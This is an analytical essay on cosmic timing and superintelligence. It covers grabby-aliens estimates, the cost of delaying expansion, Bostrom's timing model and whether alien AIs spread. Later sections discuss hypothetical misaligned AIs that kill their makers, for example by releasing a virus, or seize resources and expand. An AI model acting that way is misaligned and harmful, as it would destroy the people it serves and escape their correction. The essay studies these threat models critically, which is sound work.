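A host might want newcomers not to build superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that an antagonistic or quarrelsome superintelligence may be unwelcome. Suppose the host would gain 10 units of whatever it values from a cooperative superintelligence and lose 90 from an antagonistic one. It would then want humans to build one only if the chance of getting a cooperative one was above 90 per cent. Nobody knows what the host's real gains and losses would be, or how likely humans are to produce a cooperative superintelligence.

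Bostrom answers that a superintelligence aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. It could judge the host's preferences better than we can. Building one would then be reversible, so the host would risk little.

However, this protects the host only from a superintelligence that is already on its side. An antagonistic one, which the host would most want to prevent, would keep running. Shutting down also doesn't undo what has happened, since the people who built the superintelligence would still know how to build another. Bostrom recognises that never creating a superintelligence could differ in value from creating one and then not continuing it.

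A civilisation that abstains can also wait for evidence of what the host wants and then change its mind, as long as it can still build superintelligence. Bostrom would object that it may lose that ability. His case for building therefore depends on abstention being harder to reverse than building a superintelligence that turns out to be unwelcome.

In the 2022 draft, Bostrom suggests that cosmic cooperation is worth some investment if it has even a small chance of working. His example is rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into the house, partly as a cooperative gesture towards "the great unknown". Building a superintelligence that might kill its makers would need a much better reason than a gesture that takes a minute and harms nobody.

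## When other civilisations could arrive, and what waiting costs

A rival has to reach a civilisation to compete with it, whereas a cosmic host might matter even to a civilisation it could never reach. How long a rival would take to arrive depends on how far away the nearest expanding civilisation is, when it set out and how fast it travels. Nobody has seen one, so the estimates start from when we appeared, what sort of planet we live on, and the fact that the sky looks empty.

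### Why humans look early

Hanson and colleagues build on a statistical model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Dead matter has to pass through several steps, including simple life and complex life, before it becomes a technological civilisation. A step is "hard" if it would take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never complete all the steps. If there are *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them within time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ.

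Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and in any one cell each mutation would usually take far longer than a lifetime. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, and roughly 40 per cent of people develop cancer.

Earth's history can be used to roughly estimate *n*, the number of hard steps. On the rare planets that complete every hard step in time, each step takes equally long on average, however difficult it is, and about the same amount of time is left over at the end. Earth stays habitable for complex life for about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(*n* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives about four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and using 0.4 instead of 1.1 gives about twelve. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate and consider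 anything from three to twelve plausible.

If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce one. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the sun, some of them roughly two thousand times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all civilisations should appear on them in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so humans seem to have appeared very early.

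Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival with a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe and stop others from arising in the regions they hold, no new civilisations will appear in the distant future, and a date like ours is ordinary. The usual alternative is that planets of small, long-lived stars are barren because of flares, tidal locking (one side always facing the star) or lost atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life must follow a path much like the one it took on Earth. Many planets seem to be covered by oceans, for example, where most of these problems would matter little.

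### How far, how fast and how soon

The model has only three parameters. One is the number of hard steps, which determines how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilisations rises over time. Another is the overall level of that rate, which Hanson and colleagues estimate by assuming that today is a typical date for such a civilisation to begin. This estimate holds even if humans never become grabby, just as someone can estimate a planet's gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping.

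The third parameter is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues infer from the fact that we see no other civilisations. If they expanded slowly, we would probably see the regions they occupy, most of which would look much larger than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, we are unlikely to see any, because their ships arrive soon after the light that would reveal them. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly with what we see, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

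In a press release, Grabby Aliens (2021), they put the density of such civilisations at roughly one per million galaxies. With the galaxy counts in their paper, that is about one in every cube of space 800 million light-years across. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. For two combinations of parameters, the paper gives the time until our descendants, if they expanded, would meet another grabby civilisation:

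| Hard-step power and speed | 1% chance of meeting by | 25% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, half the speed of light | 19 million years | 488 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| 12, three quarters of the speed of light | 6 million years | 188 million years | 882 million years |

These are meetings between two frontiers, somewhere between their home planets. If humans stayed at home, the others would have to cover the whole distance, which would take about twice as long, and rather more once we allow for the expansion of space.

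The model also limits how near we should expect quiet civilisations to be, including any that have abstained and stayed at home. If they last a million years on average, there must be more than a thousand of them for every grabby one before we should expect even one to be active anywhere we can now see. The ratio must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active in our own galaxy today. One member of the team asked people on Twitter about humanity's prospects, and the median answer implied a ratio of about 2.5. At that ratio, the chance that our galaxy has ever contained another quiet civilisation is below about one in 4,000. People who are optimistic about humanity's chances of spreading should therefore expect hardly any civilisations of either kind within millions of light-years.

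Soares arrived at a compatible distance with much simpler reasoning. In his 2022 essay, he says that Hanson influenced much of his thinking, though he had not read the grabby aliens paper. He starts from how much later humans appeared than they might have. Intelligent life could perhaps have evolved on Earth 100 million years sooner, in the age of the dinosaurs. If civilisations were common within 100 million light-years, some would have arisen that much earlier, and the resource-hungry ones would have reached Earth before we evolved. So the nearest are probably farther away than that. By the same reasoning, aliens with a billion years' head start are probably more than a billion light-years away. Soares treats ten billion years as a weak upper limit on how late we might be.

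The estimate assumes that expanders travel at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, they could have covered only 50 million light-years in 100 million years. It also depends on a guess about dinosaurs. But it doesn't rely on Hanson's hard steps or any view about the planets of small stars, and even a tenfold error would leave the neighbours well outside our galaxy.

### Whether anyone is there at all

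Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, think the universe may well look empty because it is. They trace the paradox to the habit of using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. In their toy example, nine factors multiply together to give the chance of intelligent life at each of 100 billion stars, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, we should expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty more than 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make life very rare, a possibility that single best guesses leave out.

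The real uncertainties are much wider. Nobody knows how easily life begins, and Sandberg and colleagues argue that estimates of the rate could reasonably differ by 200 orders of magnitude or more. Including this and the other uncertainties, they estimate a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The lack of signals from nearby stars barely changes these figures, but the absence of any settlement in our part of the galaxy, if we can rely on that, raises them to 99.6 and 85 per cent.

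Their figures concern civilisations that exist now, but a rival could still arise during the next billion years. They also leave out the argument from earliness. Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, combines the two approaches. It starts from assumptions close to those of Sandberg and colleagues, then takes into account when we appeared, the age of our planet and the fact that we see no other civilisations. Its results depend almost entirely on how we are supposed to reason from our own existence.

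Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers like us, Cook finds it almost certain that expanding civilisations lie within the region light from here can still reach. Under the self-sampling assumption, we instead reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers that actually exist in some chosen group, which favours hypotheses that make us typical of that group. When the group is everyone in a civilisation that hasn't expanded, Cook gets an 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. This falls to 64 per cent with more hopeful starting assumptions about life and rises to 92 per cent with less hopeful ones. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and astronomical observations can't settle the question.

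Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the second rule but still infer that aliens exist. Cook traces the difference to a possible inconsistency. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they conclude that we are early by comparing us with civilisations on all planets, including very long-lived ones. Suppose equal numbers of planets stay habitable for 5 billion and 100 billion years, and nobody expands. About one civilisation in 21 arises on a short-lived planet like ours if there is one hard step, but only one in 64 million does if there are six. So if we include long-lived planets in the comparison, our presence on a short-lived one is strong evidence that there are few hard steps, in which case we may not be very early.

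Hanson replies in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that this repeats his own point. He agrees that without a deadline, we have to believe either that there are few hard steps or that planets don't stay habitable for long. But a deadline would deny long-lived planets the time that would have made them so productive, which removes most of the evidence against many hard steps. He also complains that Cook's starting assumptions nearly rule out Hanson's conclusion, since they put the median for the longest habitable lifetime at about 10 billion years, when the median planet lasts about 5,000 billion. Cook did try a median of 500 billion years and still got a 58 per cent chance that we are alone.

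Hanson "happily" concedes a weaker effect in favour of short-lived planets, and he admits that few hard steps or short habitable lifetimes could explain why we appeared this early without any aliens. He and his colleagues were much more confident in their press release, where they wrote that "aliens really are out there". Our early appearance is evidence for expanding civilisations, but its strength depends on whether planets of small stars can support advanced life, which astronomers may eventually find out. If such planets can, Cook's calculation under the self-sampling assumption would also favour neighbours.

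Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use the self-indication assumption to work out how fast and how often civilisations are likely to expand. They call the maximum practical speed of expansion *v*, and the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand *q*. Under this assumption, we should divide our prior probability for each speed by *v*³ and our prior probability for each *q* by *q*, and then rescale, because slow or rare expansion leaves more empty space in which civilisations like ours can arise. Someone who thought speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of the speed of light equally likely would become 99.9 per cent confident of the lower one. Someone who thought *q* equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 would become 90 per cent confident of 0.1.

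A low *q* could mean that civilisations destroy themselves, or that they voluntarily give up dangerous technology. The calculation makes every independent and universal obstacle to expansion look more likely, so it gives some support to both fears about our survival and the idea that many civilisations hold back. An empty sky doesn't change the estimate of *q*, but it does change the estimate of speed, because slow expanders ought to be visible in large numbers. A perfect survey that found none would completely cancel the shift towards low speeds. Olson and Ord don't say how close existing surveys come to that.

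All inferences from the sky assume that we would recognise an expanding civilisation if we saw one, which we might not if it used small probes like Ivliev's. On his view, the facts behind the Hanson model limit how densely such civilisations can be scattered through space, but the civilisations needn't be visible. Hanson and colleagues allow for a milder version, in which alien territory has subtle borders that we haven't yet noticed. In that case the empty sky would place no limit on how fast the civilisations expand, and astronomers could look for the borders as long circular arcs. Some probes might already be in the solar system, and Ivliev mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to look for alien artefacts in photographs of the moon.

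### What a late start costs

Suppose a rival civilisation is one billion light-years away, and it and humanity start expanding at the same time, both at half the speed of light. They meet after a billion years, 500 million light-years from each home.

Now let humanity start *T* years late. With *D* for the distance between the homes and *v* for the speed, the frontiers meet *t* years after the rival sets out, where

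*vt* + *v*(*t* − *T*) = *D*, so *t* = *D*/2*v* + *T*/2.

By then humanity has expanded for *t* − *T* years and holds *D*/2 − *vT*/2 light-years of the line between them, so it has lost *vT*/2 to the delay. It loses 250 light-years out of 500 million if it waits a thousand years, and 250,000 if it waits a million. The second figure is only about a tenth of the distance to Andromeda. Because stars are gathered into galaxies with vast gaps between them, the border might move that far without humanity losing any stars.

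As a share of what a civilisation would otherwise have held along the line, the loss is *vT*/*D*. It becomes serious only when the neighbour is close:

| Distance to the rival | Share lost by waiting 1,000 years | Share lost by waiting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion light-years | 0.00005% | 0.05% |
| 100 million light-years | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| 1 million light-years | 0.05% | 50% |
| 1,000 light-years | 50% | everything |

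If rivals surrounded humanity at equal distances, small losses of volume would be about three times these figures. The formula assumes that both sides travel at the same constant speed, that nobody else takes the territory first and that the border stays where they meet. Its distances also leave out the expansion of space, which causes a small loss of its own. Cook calculates that even with no rivals, starting a century late at half the speed of light would lose us about 0.0000019 per cent of the volume we could reach.

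Waiting can gain humanity territory if we drop the assumption of equal speeds. If humanity travels at *u* and the rival at *w*, humanity's share of the line is *u*(*D* − *wT*)/(*u* + *w*). Suppose humanity spends a thousand years improving its ships and leaves at 51 per cent of the speed of light instead of 50. It then gets nearly 505 million light-years instead of 500 million. The extra speed gains about 20,000 times as much territory as the delay loses.

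A close neighbour would change this, but two neighbours are very unlikely to become able to travel at almost the same time. A neighbour 1,000 light-years away that set out now would reach Earth in 2,000 years, and a civilisation that waited that long would have nowhere left to settle. If both are certain to become able to travel at some point in the same billion years, and every moment is equally likely, the chance that they do so within 2,000 years of each other is about four in a million. The older one could nearly always have settled the whole neighbourhood before the younger one existed. Our neighbourhood appears unsettled, so either nobody near us expands or they do it without our noticing. If they expand unnoticed, a rival might already be here, and it would be too late to get ahead of it by hurrying.

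A distant rival may also have a long head start. If it set out *H* years before humanity was ready, the border lies at *D*/2 − *v*(*H* + *T*)/2. With a billion-year head start and the other figures as before, humanity gets only 250 million light-years instead of 500 million. Humanity can't change *H*, and waiting another thousand years still brings the border 250 light-years closer. That is a large share of the remaining distance only if the rival's frontier is about to arrive. In one simulated world that fits the evidence unusually well, Cook puts the chance that light from any grabby civilisation first reaches Earth in the next hundred years at about one in twenty million. Ships would arrive later. The estimate excludes the possibility that such a civilisation is already visible but unrecognised, which he thinks would account for most of the near-term danger.

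Distant competition can therefore set a deadline without giving anyone a reason to rush. A civilisation that needs superintelligence to hold its border needs it by the time the frontiers meet, which in the example is a billion years from now. If the civilisation never expands, the rival reaches its home after two billion years. Losing everything then would be a serious downside of abstaining for ever, and it would be just as serious if the civilisation took a thousand years to decide. If those thousand years raised the chance of aligning a superintelligence by even one percentage point, the expected gain in territory would be thousands of times the territory lost by waiting.

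Dangers at home are more likely to decide whether waiting is wise. If the risk of extinction were only one in 100,000 each year, a thousand-year wait would carry a risk of about 1 per cent, thousands of times what the civilisation would lose to its rivals by waiting. Asteroids, wars and engineered plagues are therefore better reasons than aliens to hurry for the sake of the distant future. The calculation also assumes that the civilisation will eventually start, which Bostrom's worry about permanent stagnation calls into question.

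### Waiting when people are dying

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom favours a much shorter wait, but not because of rivals. He deliberately leaves out aliens, simulations and other "arcane" considerations, and asks only what would be best for people already alive.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, an average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The limit is this high because he assumes such long lives. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60,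 the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 per cent.

In Bostrom's model, some delay is often worthwhile if safety improves with time, but usually less than ten years. The longest delays come when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless. Delays also get longer if people care less about years in the distant future. If the initial risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice in the model is never to build superintelligence.

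A rough calculation shows why a few years matter so much to people now alive. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, with the same chance of dying each year, has a 78 per cent chance of surviving a ten-year wait. To make up for that risk, the wait would have to raise the chance of a safe outcome from, say, 70 per cent to about 90. In the contest with a rival a billion light-years away, the same ten years would move the border by two and a half light-years, less than the distance to the nearest star. Even a thousand-year wait, which nobody now alive would survive, would make almost no difference to that contest.

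Bostrom's argument would be just as strong in a universe with no other civilisations, because it depends on ageing and on counting only existing people. He points out that he reached a different answer in 2003 by counting future generations too, since even very long delays can then be best if they make extinction less likely. A civilisation could remove much of the pressure by curing ageing without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine gave people the same 1,400 years, in equally good health, the risk worth taking in his simplest model would fall from 97 per cent to zero.

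## What changes if alignment succeeds or fails elsewhere

Estimates of when other civilisations might arrive don't distinguish a living species from a machine that has replaced one. The difference could affect how many visitors reach a civilisation that has chosen not to build superintelligence, and what they do with the places they take.

Suppose one civilisation builds a superintelligence and another abstains. If alignment succeeds and the makers expand, the abstaining civilisation eventually meets their descendants, who have a superintelligence working for them. If alignment fails and the AI expands, the abstaining civilisation meets the AI, perhaps hundreds of millions of years after its makers died. If alignment fails but the AI perishes too or stays at home, the abstaining civilisation meets no one.

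Civilisations that solve alignment might also stay at home. If success and failure at alignment are both common, the threat from superintelligent rivals disappears only if successful civilisations nearly always stay at home and failed ones nearly always leave nothing behind that spreads. If almost all civilisations succeed, or almost all fail, only the condition for that outcome has to hold.

### Garrett's filter

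In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that civilisations that fail at alignment do go quiet. He thinks AI may be a great filter, a barrier that almost no civilisation gets past, because it advances so much faster than space travel. Better AI mainly takes data and computing power, while settling other planets takes energy, new materials and bodies that can withstand the conditions. A typical species would therefore develop superintelligence within decades, but might need centuries to found a colony that could survive alone. Until then, a single disaster on its home planet could destroy it.

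From this Garrett infers that a civilisation sends out radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years. He puts the rate at which the galaxy produces potentially habitable planets at about 0.1 a year. If one in ten of those planets goes on to produce a technological civilisation, the number transmitting at any time is

*N* ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × *L* = 0.01*L*,

where *L* is the lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the whole galaxy, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

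Rare civilisations would explain the silence just as well as short-lived ones. Garrett notes that biologists would put the one-in-ten figure many orders of magnitude lower. At one in ten million, each civilisation could transmit for 100 million years and we should still expect only one at a time. The short lifetime follows from Garrett's assumptions about AI, and the silence doesn't confirm it.

Garrett describes two ways in which AI could end a civilisation. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons, and a conflict might then escalate to nuclear war faster than anyone intended. Or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a deadly virus. Unlike the war, which could leave a dead planet, the virus would leave a superintelligence with nobody to restrain it. Garrett says that a civilisation of machines would be especially good at spreading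 through the galaxy, and he takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence for his filter. But the virus would kill only the makers, so he still needs to explain what would stop the machines from spreading.

In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Craig Walton argues that an AI aggressive enough to wipe out its makers would probably still try to expand afterwards. For AI to explain why we see no other civilisations, every such AI would have to destroy itself after killing its makers but before spreading into space. Walton finds this contrived and thinks it more likely that we are the first in our galaxy to get this far. One reader suggested that an AI could copy enough of its makers' skills to destroy them, yet still make serious errors in unfamiliar situations, one of which eventually destroys the AI as well. It is much harder to believe that this would happen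 to every AI than that it would happen to one.

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) gives a more general reason to expect a misaligned AI to spread. More matter and energy help with almost any goal, so a powerful AI will tend to acquire them unless its designers carefully prevent it. Even if most advanced aliens are "monks who have forsaken all worldly gain", their accidents with superintelligence could be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. In Olson's model, whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps all of it, because self-reproducing spacecraft can fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to travel between galaxies. An AI released by accident would therefore claim as much space as a civilisation that deliberately began expanding at the same time.

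Olson's argument establishes a tendency toward expansion, and some goals would be exceptions. An AI that cared only about the next thousand years would have no use for another galaxy. But if misaligned AIs get their goals by accident, it would be surprising if none of them had goals that rewarded expansion.

### The chance that a visitor is a misaligned AI

Among civilisations that build superintelligence, let *m* be the share whose alignment fails. Let *e* be the chance that a misaligned AI expands, and *a* the chance that a civilisation with an aligned one does. If all expanders are equally likely to reach us, the chance that an arriving power is a misaligned AI is

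P(misaligned) = *me* / (*me* + (1 − *m*)*a*).

The denominator is the share of builders that lead to any expansion at all, which the last column gives:

| *m* | *e* | *a* | Chance that a visitor is a misaligned AI | Share of builders that lead to expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.1 | 83% | 40% |

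Soares's guess matches the top row. He put *m* at a third, and his split between evolved aliens and alien-built AI implies that *e* and *a* are equal, though not necessarily 1. Equal values cancel, so the chance that a visitor is misaligned is *m*.

He admits he doesn't have much of an argument for putting *m* at a third. He has a general sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard", and he guesses that a fair number of alien species are cleverer or better coordinated than humans when they reach our level of technology. A species with a hive mind, for instance, would have no internal rivals, so it would have no need to rush. He would have guessed lower if humans, the only technological species he knows of, did not seem so self-destructive. Someone who shared his pessimism about humans but thought they were typical might put *m* at 0.9 and expect nine in ten visitors to be misaligned AIs.

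If misaligned AIs never expand, *e* is zero and every visitor is a civilisation that solved alignment. An abstaining civilisation is still in danger from those visitors. With *m* at 0.9, one builder in ten still expands. Since these civilisations are scattered through three-dimensional space, a tenfold cut in their number puts the nearest only a little over twice as far away. A filter like Garrett's would have to stop almost everyone before an abstaining civilisation could rely on it. We also can't use the filter to reduce Hanson and colleagues' estimate of how many civilisations expand, because they infer that number from when we appeared and from the empty sky. If most civilisations fail quietly, that would be partly why the number is so low.

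The bottom row of the table describes something like Olson's monks. If only one successful civilisation in ten expands, while every misaligned AI does, five visitors in six are misaligned. If successful civilisations never expand, all the visitors are misaligned, even if failures are very rare. Restraint among successful civilisations makes visits less common by removing the visitors who might have been friendly.

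### Whether advanced AIs expand

In May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov gave a reason to think that both *e* and *a* may be low. According to Ivliev's summary, civilisations hand more decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to manage, and a rational AI would have no interest in building a galactic empire for prestige. Universe Today mentions romance as another human motive for space travel that such an AI would reject.

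Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. Anyone who wants to survive has a reason to keep copies elsewhere. Let *V* be the value a civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, *p* the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy it if it had no backup, and *c* the share of its energy that a backup programme would use. Then a backup is worth making if

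*pV* > *c*.

By Ivliev's figures, a ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, about what humanity now uses in two or three seconds. When a probe takes so little energy, even a small chance of danger is enough to justify sending some.

The condition leaves out the danger that a backup might become a rival. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in 2024 that machine intelligence, free from natural selection, need not be aggressive or expansionist. Walton replies that selection would return as soon as such an intelligence spread, much as in Hanson's argument about interstellar colonists. Distant copies couldn't stay synchronised, because no signal travels faster than light, and each would have to adapt to local materials. An AI determined not to evolve would have to stay where it was. Unless error correction can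 keep its copies faithful, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect, an AI with a precise goal therefore has a reason not to expand, even if it isn't kind.

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that advanced AIs would gain little from taking a whole galaxy. People's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of their resources, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. If that were true of an AI, it would benefit as much from going from one star to ten as from going from 10 billion to 100 billion. Backups have diminishing returns too. If each independent copy has an even chance of surviving, the chance that at least one does is 99.9 per cent with ten copies and 99.9999 per cent with twenty. Ivliev's motive therefore justifies a few outposts, but not many more.

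Vallstrom also expects evolution to make AIs cooperative, for the same reasons it made humans cooperative. A hunter who has killed more than she can eat loses little by sharing, and may survive a later run of bad luck because somebody shares with her. The richer the parties are, the less they lose by being generous. But this kind of cooperation requires neighbours who can return a favour or refuse one, and an AI that has killed its makers and is alone within a million light-years has none.

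Logarithmic returns also describe human welfare, and an AI's preferences need not follow the same pattern. An AI that wanted as many copies of some object as possible would value the last 90 billion stars 10 billion times as much as the first nine. Even for humans, the logarithm applies to one person's benefit from extra wealth. If a thousandfold increase in territory supports a thousand times as many people, the total benefit can increase a thousandfold too.

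Vallstrom tentatively infers from the absence of visible expansion that AI tends to turn out well. If old superintelligences exist and none has used the Milky Way as raw material, the methods that produce superintelligence presumably don't tend to produce the kind that would. The inference fails if no old superintelligences exist. It is also weak because, if an AI had used up the Milky Way before humans evolved, we would not exist to observe it.

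Popov and Vallstrom may well be right about most advanced AIs, and if so *e* is low. But an abstaining civilisation needs *e* to be almost zero, because the danger comes from the minority of AIs whose goals are better served by every additional star. Ivliev's probes pose much less of a threat, because they might watch living worlds without landing and take their materials from airless bodies. So *e* should count only AIs that would take inhabited systems.

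### How much it matters who arrives

In the 2022 essay, Soares ranks four possible rulers of humanity's part of the universe by how good he thinks the result would be. Humans with an aligned superintelligence come first, followed by humans without one, a random alien species that does what it would want on reflection, and a random misaligned AI. He has a vague intuition that the value drops by a big factor at each step.

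He ranks aliens above misaligned AI because aliens evolved. Evolution may have given them some recognisable concerns, such as caring for their young, while AI developers select for success at tasks. He also thinks aliens are more likely to be conscious. He gives odds of one to two or one to three that many advanced alien species are conscious rather than few, though he sees about a one-in-four chance that his thinking here contains a huge mistake. He is about 90 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of superintelligences created at random would be conscious. He would welcome meeting aliens once humanity is strong enough to deal with them as an equal, although humanity would then control less space.

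He is less sure that humans without superintelligence would do better than aliens with it. He describes the choice as between a great deal of an alien ant-queen's will and a small amount of badly implemented fun, and he would choose the fun. He judges each outcome by what humans would value on reflection, so an alien philosopher would presumably rank humans third.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step down the ranking divides the value by ten, so that the four futures are worth 1,000, 100, 10 and 1. Keep Soares's guess that humans who never build superintelligence have a four-in-five chance of losing control to others. We can then calculate what abstaining is worth, and how likely alignment would have to be on Earth before building superintelligence was better than never building it:

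| Alignment elsewhere | Value if others take over | Value of abstaining | Building is better if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs never expand | 10 | 28 | 2.7% |
| One third fail, and both kinds expand equally often | 7 | 25.6 | 2.5% |
| Nine tenths fail, and both kinds expand equally often | 1.9 | 21.5 | 2.1% |

On these numbers, whether alignment succeeds elsewhere hardly affects the decision. The value assigned to a future with an aligned superintelligence matters far more. Lowering it from 1,000 to 200 would raise the thresholds to between 10 and 14 per cent. The calculation leaves out the interests of people alive today, whom a misaligned AI would probably kill. It also leaves out the option of waiting, which Soares prefers to the two options compared here.

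### Whether other civilisations are worth about the same

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Maxime Riché asks what would follow if Soares's ranking were wrong and a spacefaring civilisation from Earth produced, on average, about as much value per unit of resources as others do. Riché combines this with the hypothesis that other civilisations will eventually claim most of the resources humanity could use, whether or not humanity expands. If both are true, it matters little whether humanity expands into space, and much more what kind of spacefaring civilisation it becomes.

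Riché later estimated that others would recover at least 84 per cent of the resources we might have used. The figure depends on evidential decision theory, which treats our choices as evidence about the choices of others like us. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Riché quotes, thinks 90 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that aliens would settle the same star systems. Toby Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

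The main argument for similar value is that we know too little about how a species' origins shape its distant future to say whether descendants of humans would do better or worse than anyone else. Strong selection may also mean that only a narrow range of species ever becomes spacefaring. But humans are more likely than aliens to share human values, and if there are no objective moral truths for everyone to discover, that advantage may last. The writer Brian Tomasik thinks humans may be unusually compassionate, but that a civilisation modelled on human minds might also contain more of what we would call suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer Riché quotes, contrasts the gradual extension of moral concern to strangers and some animals with genocide and factory farming.

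Whether the two hypotheses hold makes a practical difference. Suppose humanity has 100 possible futures. In 50 it never goes to space, in 25 it spreads with an aligned AI, and in 25 a misaligned AI from Earth spreads. The chance of an aligned expansion is 25 per cent, but the chance that an expansion is aligned, if one happens, is 50 per cent. If better protection against pandemics turns 20 of the futures without space travel into expansions, half of them aligned, the chance of an aligned expansion rises to 35 per cent, but the chance that any expansion is aligned stays at 50 per cent (35 out of 70). If other civilisations would have used the same resources in space equally well, the long-term gain is close to zero, though the people saved from pandemics would still benefit.

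Preventing a misaligned AI from leaving Earth has the opposite effect. If this succeeds in 15 of the 25 misaligned futures, the chance of an aligned expansion stays at 25 per cent, but the share of expansions that are aligned rises to 25 out of 35, or 71 per cent. Riché suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against colonising space, which developers could remove once they were sure they could correct the AI. In the formula for visitors, this lowers *e* for AIs built on Earth. It would not help humans the AI had already killed, but it would protect an abstaining civilisation elsewhere, for which a misaligned AI from Earth is as dangerous as one from any other planet.

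If Riché's hypotheses are true, the universe loses less than Soares fears when a civilisation abstains and is eventually overrun, because its successors will put its stars to comparable use. That would not help the civilisation's inhabitants. The hypotheses also don't make it harmless to release a misaligned AI, a possibility one sceptical reader raised. Other civilisations are presumably a mixture of alignment successes and failures, so an AI known to be misaligned would be worse than their average.

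The same reader objected that humans have some influence over their own future and none over an alien one. Riché replied that the hypothesis is about average value, not how much difference anyone can make. Suppose alien civilisations produce 50 units of value per galaxy, and ours would too without a special effort to improve it. If that effort raises our figure to 60, humanity's expansion is worth 10 units more per galaxy than alien expansion in its place. But aliens can make such efforts too, and their average should already include them. The reader's point is a good reason to improve our own future, which Riché also recommends, but it favours our expansion over theirs only if we expect to try harder than they do or to have more success.

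## Whether contact between civilisations would mean attack

A civilisation with gentle values might still attack another out of fear, and according to the dark forest argument, it would have good reason to. The name comes from a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, who pictures the universe as a forest where armed hunters hide from each other and shoot anyone they find. Naudé gives both this argument and the colonisation imperative as reasons to expect danger from an alien AI.

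The argument that contact would mean attack has two premises. The first is that civilisations cannot be certain of each other's intentions, because they share no language, their messages take years or centuries to arrive, and they may want the same finite resources. The second is that a weak civilisation may suddenly become strong, so a neighbour that is harmless today may be able to destroy others before they learn whether it is friendly. If both premises are true, it seems safer to destroy a neighbour while that is still possible. Building a superintelligence is the clearest example of how a civilisation might suddenly become strong.

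### A game in which striking always wins

Naudé presents the argument as two small games, following an analysis by Yasser (2020). In one, Earth chooses whether to broadcast its position. A civilisation at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun, hears any broadcast and can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives Earth −1 and the neighbour a benefit *b*, the value of removing a possible future threat. Every other outcome gives both sides 0. The neighbour therefore strikes if it hears a broadcast, so Earth does best to stay silent.

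In the other game, the neighbour already knows about Earth and moves first:

| Neighbour | Earth | Neighbour's payoff | Earth's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Has no chance to act | *b* | −1 |
| Does nothing | Strikes | −1 | *b* |
| Does nothing | Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The neighbour gets *b* by striking and at most 0 by waiting, so striking is best however small *b* is.

The payoffs guarantee this result. A strike uses no resources, never fails and leaves nobody to retaliate, while friendly contact is worth nothing to either side. The neighbour even gains *b*, which is supposed to be the value of preventing an attack, by destroying a civilisation that would never have attacked.

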